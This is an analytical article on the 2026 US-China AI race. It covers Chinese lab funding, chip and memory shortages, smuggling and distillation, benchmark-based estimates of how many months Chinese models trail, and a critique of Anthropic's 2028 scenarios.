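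The best-funded Chinese lab is probably DeepSeek. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.4 billion by June. In October it raised almost $16 billion more from technology companies and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds add up to about a tenth of the $237 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in their four big rounds of 2026. In November alone, Anthropic raised five times DeepSeek's total.

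The gap in spending on data centres is similar. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire's main explanation is that Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill more data centres. If so, giving them more money would do little to close the gap.

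### Cheap power, vouchers and the AI+ programme

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. An operator that got the full discount would still pay at least 25% less for power than one using Nvidia chips at full price. The subsidy removes a reason to prefer Nvidia, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

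Some cities also give companies vouchers for renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $89 million) in vouchers in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 10 MW for a year, which is useful to startups but far too little to train a leading model.

The government's most prominent AI policy is the AI+ programme, which China's cabinet published in August 2025. It aims to spread the use of AI through industry, science, consumer products, public services and government, with more than 70% of the country using AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models that are some months behind the best.

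### Pressure to buy Chinese chips and stay in China

Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington allows the sale. In 2025 they told large internet companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's China-only chips, and Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. In 2026 they let in only a small share of the H200s that Washington had approved.

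Huawei has gained from this. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data centre business sells that much in about ten days.

McGuire interpreted Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 as a tactic for getting better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, but it is less so now that Beijing has also held back the H200. Beijing seems more likely to be protecting Huawei's customer base, although it could still be holding out for Blackwell chips.

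The government has also made it harder for AI companies to leave. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta for more than $2 billion that December. Chinese regulators then demanded that the companies undo the sale, ChinaTechNews reports, and Manus became independent again. It soon raised $500 million, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States.

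These measures keep talented people and their companies in China. They also make the companies less attractive to foreign investors, who may not be able to sell their shares to an American buyer. The US government has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so both governments have pushed Chinese labs towards state money.

### Why China cannot make enough AI chips

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits fit more computing power into the same area. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and makes faults more likely. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chips, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used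 for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million in the same area.

Faults matter more on large chips. If they are scattered evenly, the share of chips that work (the yield) falls exponentially as the area grows:

yield = e^(−faults per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² AI chips would work at the same fault rate. Huawei built its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, from two pieces of about 665 mm² each. For the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, it reduced the pieces to about 400 mm². At the same fault rate, this would raise the share of pieces that work from 18% to 35%, but the newer chip is less powerful than the one it replaced.

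Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026.

China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to replace the imports. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory, by the end of 2026 with a yield of 20–30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that CXMT's samples performed more like the previous generation. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose.

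In December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own memory, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. Huawei is also designing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the density of data connections of Samsung's and SK hynix's current products. But the memory would still have to be manufactured, and Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

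### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The most quoted forecast is that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* paper uses these figures, but they come from McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and argues for keeping the controls. McGuire took the speed of each chip from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by an assumed number of chips.

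The 4% and 2% are McGuire's high estimates. They assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and then about 10 million. McGuire's central case assumes half as many Huawei chips.

Epoch AI later made a more detailed estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. It expects 1.5 million in 2026:

- 750,000 with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make
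- 430,000 with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with HBM smuggled in 2026

In total, these have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output.

| Estimate of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, high case | 4% | 2% |
| McGuire, central case | under 3% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | under 4%, at most 6% | no estimate |
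| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 0.5% | about 1% |

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 may be slightly high. It assumes enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips, but CXMT was still preparing to make HBM3E in October. Without those chips, Huawei's share would fall from 3.8% to 3.3%.

Neither estimate compares the two countries directly. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips to Huawei, so the Chinese total is about a quarter higher than Huawei's. The American total is also higher than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon design their own chips.

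Some forecasts for China are more optimistic. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of 2025, with AI chips needing at most 20,000 of the 60,000 advanced wafers SMIC could process each month in 2026. That may be right, but the forecast covers processors, and Huawei cannot sell a processor without memory. Forkast, a news site, cites a projection by Bernstein that Chinese companies will supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027 and have more capacity than they need by 2028. The 55% is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei can win most of the Chinese market while making a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. A surplus by 2028 is harder to believe when sellers are raising prices and asking customers to find their own memory.

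Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its newest system is designed to connect 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but distant chips in Huawei's system have to share slower connections. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

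### Ways round the shortage

The table below compares Chinese labs' main sources of chips, measured in H100s. It leaves out rented chips, for which there is no good estimate.

| Source of chips | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- |
| Huawei's 2026 output, from Epoch AI | 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 |
| H200s delivered to Chinese companies in 2026 | about 100,000 |
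| Chips smuggled in 2024, middle estimate | roughly 140,000, depending on the models |

**Renting abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This was generally legal until the US rule of November 2026, so the companies had little reason to hide it. If the new rule works, their next models should arrive later or depend more on chips in China.

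**Smuggling.** American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American officials and news reports have claimed that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips. Nvidia called an earlier report about smuggled chips at DeepSeek far-fetched, but it had a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, which could lead to tighter controls. The evidence on smuggled memory is weaker, because Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' sales and calls the result highly speculative.

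Smuggling more memory would not bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. Epoch AI tested a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

**Using fewer chips.** DeepSeek published the best-known example in December 2024, when it reported training its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excluded the experiments before the final run. Anthropic argues that efficient methods multiply the value of compute and that labs need compute to discover those methods. American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips. Efficiency has clearly helped Chinese labs stay close, but a year after the V3 report, DeepSeek still named compute as a major constraint.

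In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's labs depend on.

In a May 2026 ChinAI essay, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions the accusation. He doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. He also cites an argument that Anthropic's broad definition of distillation could hurt American developers. These are fair objections to Anthropic as the accuser and to some of the remedies, but they do not show that the copying was unimportant.

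The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped Chinese models either. At 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But labs use such data mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can change a model a lot. A better test would be whether Chinese models fell further behind after American labs blocked the accounts.

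### Gulf money in China

Gulf funds own parts of Chinese AI companies. Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7 joined a funding round of about $400 million for the Chinese lab Zhipu in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing in January 2026, and Lunate took over G42's stake in ByteDance. Belbagi reported that China was also the Gulf funds' second-largest destination for investment in the first half of 2026, though that ranking covers every industry.

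The funds are backing both US and Chinese AI companies, but they have put more money into the US ones. MGX invested an estimated $7.4 billion in Anthropic, about twenty times the size of the whole Zhipu round, which several investors shared. The funds seem to want a stake in whichever companies succeed. This can be awkward. When Anthropic accused MiniMax of copying Claude, Abu Dhabi's state funds had recently invested in both companies.

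Gulf money probably affects the race even less in China than in America. Chinese state investors could easily replace it, and extra cash does not get a lab past the limits on chips and memory. The Gulf could help Chinese labs much more by renting them American chips.

China has little computing power to offer in return, so the UAE gave up little of it by choosing American suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei was offering Gulf buyers a few thousand older AI chips and remote access to a larger system in China. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips approved for the UAE that year had as much processing power as half of Huawei's 2025 output. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 13 years to make enough chips to match the computing power of the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi if it were filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

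Chinese models are a more realistic offer, because developers can download many of them free. Aramco has run DeepSeek's models in its own data centre. Researchers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on a model from Alibaba and presented the result as a national achievement. A Gulf state can use American chips and Chinese models at the same time.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Some Chinese labs are certainly pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to it (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State-backed institutions invested in the company five months later, presumably knowing that this was its goal. The Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it that year. A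 national plan from 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic also cites the tens of billions of dollars that the state has put into AI and chips, and concludes that the party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Liang's aims are not the government's, and he kept control of DeepSeek by leading its first large funding round himself. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. Most of the state's money has gone into chips, which China would want for phones, cars and weapons even if nobody expected AGI.

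The opposite reading is based on what the government tells officials to do. AI+ sets targets for adoption, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Local funds back robots and factory equipment. Ding's research supports part of this reading, because he finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. He also finds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so Beijing may stress adoption because China is weak at it.

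Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI speeds up its own development, as it has begun to do at the American labs. But what Chinese leaders expect is a separate question, since they could overestimate or underestimate how quickly AGI would change the balance of power. Governments also do not always publish their most important programmes.

The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of what Beijing expects than the documents are. Beijing delayed the entry of 600,000 H200s, which together have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. A government that expected the race to be decided within two years would have let them in. Beijing seems to value independence from American suppliers more than having the best model soon, which fits a long competition better than a short one.

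For now, the evidence favours the view that Chinese labs are racing to AGI with state money, while the government itself is mainly pursuing self-sufficiency and widespread use. That could change quickly. It would be a clear sign of change if the government released the H200s to one or two labs, or ordered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to pool their chips for a single training run.

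## Measuring which country is ahead

In the second half of 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to a year. The estimates differed mostly because researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another. Models are only part of the comparison, since a country can have the best model and still trail in computing power, money or users.

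### Compute by location, owner and user

A country's share of AI compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips its labs use. A site with Gulf investment can count towards a different country under each definition.

| Capacity | Location | Owner | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 is building it | Mainly OpenAI |
| Aligned Data Centers | Mainly the United States | American, Emirati and Kuwaiti investors | Aligned's tenants |
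| Sites that Alibaba and ByteDance rent in Southeast Asia | Southeast Asia | Various operators | Chinese labs |

Counting capacity by user instead of by location would move 4–11% of the world total from the UAE to the United States if American companies use the whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and world capacity triples before G42 finishes building it. Location matters most for judging who could switch a site off, and ownership matters most for judging who profits from it. Counting by user is the most useful method for judging the race to AGI, but it is also the hardest because operators rarely name their customers.

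No widely used public count gives national shares in all three ways. Anthropic's *2028* paper forecasts an 11-to-one American advantage if Washington tightens its controls. Chip output is easier to estimate, and Huawei will probably make under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But that comparison understates China's position because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese labs rent, smuggle or already own. Counting gigawatts makes China look stronger because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

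A lead in compute also produces a smaller lead in models than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as many operations to train GPT-5 as the Chinese lab Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. For xAI's Grok 4 the ratio was 86. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities when it came out, six and a half months later. (Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, so the ratios could be well off.)

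### From test scores to months

The US government's evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI runs many models on the same tasks and then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. It borrows the method from school testing, where examiners use it to compare students. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

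p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

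Analysts can measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first had the ability that a Chinese model has now. CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average uses data up to about the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports a four-month gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. This is close to a comparison of China with America, but Google and OpenAI also release open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

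### A worked example

Z.ai, the Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025.

16 June 2026 − 11 December 2025 = 187 days, or 6.1 months

The same Chinese model gives other answers when the test changes:

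| Test | Closest American model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| CAISI, hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026, and its successor | At most 2 months |

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so their results usually make their models look better than they are. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro implied that it was two months behind US models, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and it is kept secret so that labs cannot train on it. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of published maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

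CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer. In August 2026, a Democratic congressman complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results (Khanna, 2026). But Britain's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions from its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, whereas open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

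The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on how they are matched. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The gap is eight months if Kimi K2.6 is matched to GPT-5, which it outscored, and five months if it is matched to the first American model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Either rule is defensible, but an analyst has to use the same one every time. The scores are also uncertain. At the top of its error range, Kimi K2.6 would have been level with the best American models on the day of its release, although much of that error probably affects every model alike.

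### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and opinions of the gap between American and Chinese AI shifted within days. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and that only the two newest American models did better. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate that the gap was six to eight months.

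Moonshot's own benchmarks supported the same conclusion, though less decisively. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of them. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests and called the result preliminary, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

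Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. By December it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, while on a different index it reached the level of one American model within 93 days (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

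The second-half results support a gap of roughly three to seven months between models that the public can use. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, gives a wider range of three to 12 months. A gap of a couple of weeks is believable only for the tests on which Chinese models do best.

### What unreleased models and distillation do to the gap

Labs finish models before they sell them, so a country has a new ability before the release date. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to pass o3's score on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, which was 9.4 months after o3's release and over 13 months after its announcement.

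Comparisons of public models also leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company made available only to selected partners in April 2026. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome exercise, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs may be holding back models too, and Anthropic reports that they increasingly keep their best ones closed. If both sides delay releases equally, the delays cancel out, so the gap would be wider than public models suggest only if American labs wait longer.

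Distillation makes it unclear whether the gap in months measures a Chinese lab's own ability. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from America, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants. A lab that copies each American model within four months will stay four months behind however fast the Americans move. If the Americans stopped, the lab would soon catch up and then have to advance at its own pace, which might be much slower.

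The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests but so badly at hacking. Public versions of American models refuse much hacking work, which would leave less for a Chinese lab to copy. The results fit that explanation, but they could also mean that Moonshot chose to concentrate on other skills.

### Why "3% behind" says little

News reports often give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cites a 2.7% gap in March from Stanford University's AI Index.

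Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. As Rogelberg (2026) explains, Arena scores measure only relative performance. If the best American model scores 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer that model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models.

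The trend in these percentages is more informative than their size, as long as the test stays the same. The percentages support the view that Chinese models became more competitive during 2026. But ordinary users may not notice a difference in ability that matters a great deal for research or hacking. Easy tests also make the gap look smaller, because every good model gets nearly everything right.

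### Revenue and capital

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and that figure had doubled every year since 2022. If it doubled again, the two American companies would still be earning almost 500 times as much.

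Z.ai is one of the few Chinese labs that publish financial accounts, but it is not the largest AI business in China. Alibaba and ByteDance earn money from AI, but outsiders cannot cleanly separate it from the rest of those companies' much larger revenue. Chinese labs also charge less than US labs, so revenue understates how much people use their models.

American companies also raise far more money. CIW puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This matches BMI's ratio of 23 to one, and both sources leave out most Chinese state funds. Investment is also an incomplete measure because companies that can afford to build may still be unable to get the chips.

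Stock market investors have valued Chinese labs highly. Z.ai's value rose from $7 billion at its January 2026 listing to $65 billion in July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. A lab with that valuation can raise money by selling a small stake.

### Adoption at home

Survey results on AI use depend heavily on the question asked. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% do so daily. Comparing the US with China would require asking the same question in both countries, but the Chinese government's target of 70% by 2027 counts smart devices as well as AI agents.

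The indirect evidence is mixed. According to DW, Chinese companies prefer open models that are "good enough" and that businesses and public services can run cheaply. China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW, although many factory robots only repeat fixed movements. Chinese businesses' low use of cloud computing counts against China, because most companies get access to large models through cloud services.

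Patents are a poor substitute for data on use. China holds 74% of the world's AI patents, but later patents cite American ones more often.

### Use abroad

Chinese models have gained many foreign users because they are cheap and often free to download. CAISI noted a rapid rise in their use worldwide in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025. *Red Lines* found Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones.

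That price difference can reverse a ranking. If Chinese and American models process equal amounts of text and the Chinese ones cost a seventeenth as much, China has half the use and under 6% of the revenue. Low prices can also exaggerate the saving, because a cheap model may need more text to finish the same job. When CAISI compared the cost of completed tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than a similar OpenAI model to 41% more expensive.

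Downloads are an even worse measure, because a single download may go unused or let a company serve millions of people. Anthropic, which sells closed American models, says large businesses abroad still mostly buy such models. A product's nationality can also be unclear. Ding notes in ChinAI that the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Emirati company running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips would count for China in a table of models and for America in a table of chips.

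### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, tries to bring these measures together. It avoids calling the competition a race, because a race has a finish line, and divides it into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models
- **Domestic adoption:** which integrate AI best into business and government
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on
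- **Resilience:** which stay politically stable as AI changes their economies

The paper ranks intelligence first because better models also win customers, but it says China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster. It says little about resilience.

Its main claim is that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments stop chip smuggling and the rental of restricted chips abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking tools, and act against distillation. Anthropic also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI. If all this happens, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for models like those American labs release in 2028. Otherwise, Chinese labs would stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres would win many customers in poorer countries.

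A 24-month lead would far exceed the largest gap Epoch AI has measured, which is 14 months. The 11-to-one compute advantage does not by itself make such a lead likely. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, despite a compute disadvantage of about the same size. Anthropic attributes such results to rented chips and distillation, so its claim depends on how far Chinese labs would fall back without them, which nobody has measured well.

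The US rule on rented chips, which took effect in November 2026, will provide a partial test. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. A six-month delay in each generation would soon produce the lead that Anthropic describes. But Moonshot is only one lab, its estimate assumes a complete cut-off, and the rule still allows small rentals.

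Every policy in the paper would either weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which undercut its prices, or enlarge its market. MGX and QIA, as Anthropic shareholders, would also benefit. In July, the company was pressing for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The paper's estimate of the current gap, at least several months, nevertheless agrees with the government tests, but its forecast of 12 to 24 months has no such outside support.

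### Ding's objections, and the replies

Jeffrey Ding, whose ChinAI essay questioned Anthropic's complaints about distillation, also calls the paper's wider argument dogmatic.

Ding objects to the new paper's short timeline. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper's horizon is 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard the whole time that AGI was two years away. The timeline matters for policy because if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, chip controls benefit America less, and China has time to build a chip industry that future controls cannot affect.

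The paper says that such systems will have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with 2027, so the change of date is less damaging than it looks. Progress in 2026 also favoured short timelines. In October, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. He had himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. A reader replied to Ding that he had dismissed the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, but Ding had discussed it briefly.

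Ding's second objection is to how quickly Anthropic expects AI to spread. Anthropic says in its paper that a military could put a new capability into the field in weeks. Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests it would take longer, since electricity changed armies slowly, and mostly through transport, communications and supply. He also cites a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product with no handwritten code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and a whole economy would have far more to reorganise than one team.

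His argument is better supported here. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though the models improved enormously that year. Hacking is an important exception, because a small expert team can use a new model at once. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could also use it without waiting for the wider economy to adapt.

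Ding also rejects the idea that either democracies will lead or authoritarian AI will prevail. He argues that companies already mix American and Chinese products, and that a capable Chinese AI industry would not by itself make other countries more repressive. The situation in late 2026 supports him on the first point. American labs lead at the frontier and in revenue, while Chinese labs are close behind on many tests and compete strongly on price. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios fits this mixture well, although its paper presents them as illustrations, not as the only possible outcomes.

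### Forecasts of who gets there first

Forecasters have been more accurate about which country would lead than about how fast AI would progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company reaches superhuman AI first. The leading Chinese lab is about six months behind in mid-2026, which is almost exactly the gap CAISI found for GLM-5.2. In the scenario, Beijing also pools its labs' chips and researchers during 2026, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

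State of AI, an annual industry report, predicted that a Chinese lab would reach first place on a major leaderboard. One reason it gave was that buyers, journalists and officials use these rankings to decide who is ahead. GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for coding agents in 2026, but Chinese models were still behind on Artificial Analysis's broader index in December. Even first place on that index would show only that a Chinese lab had the best public model that day.

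The heads of AI labs make more public forecasts than anyone else, and they need investors to believe that their company can win. Todd found that when forecasting how fast AI would improve, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, AI experts too cautious, and professional forecasters and the public least accurate. Few people have made dated predictions about which company will reach AGI first, and nobody can score those until a company reaches it.

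Between November 2025 and March 2026, first place on Epoch AI's index passed between OpenAI and Google at least four times, by margins smaller than the index's error, so the leader was always American. Given the US advantages in chips, money and current models, an American lab is the clear favourite to reach AGI first, but predicting which one is close to guesswork. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI instead of picking one, although all three will have lost the race if Google gets there first.

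### Which measures Gulf money moves

Gulf funds affect the measures of money and compute most, and the gap between the countries' models least. The estimate for that gap uses the earlier range for how much of the Gulf money other investors would have replaced.

| Measure | Latest figure | Effect of Gulf money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American compute, by location | No agreed figure | Raises it if the money builds new sites in the United States |
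| American compute, by owner | No agreed figure | Can lower it, because Gulf funds own parts of American sites |
| American compute, by user | No agreed figure | Raises it if American labs use the new capacity, including in the Gulf |
| Capability gap | Roughly 3–7 months on public models | Probably widens it by about a month or less |
| Capital | $237 billion in the labs' four big rounds of 2026 | Directly raises it, by up to about a fifth of those rounds and probably much less |
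| Revenue | About $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic | Indirect, by helping labs serve more customers |
| Adoption at home | A quarter of American businesses | Almost none in the United States |
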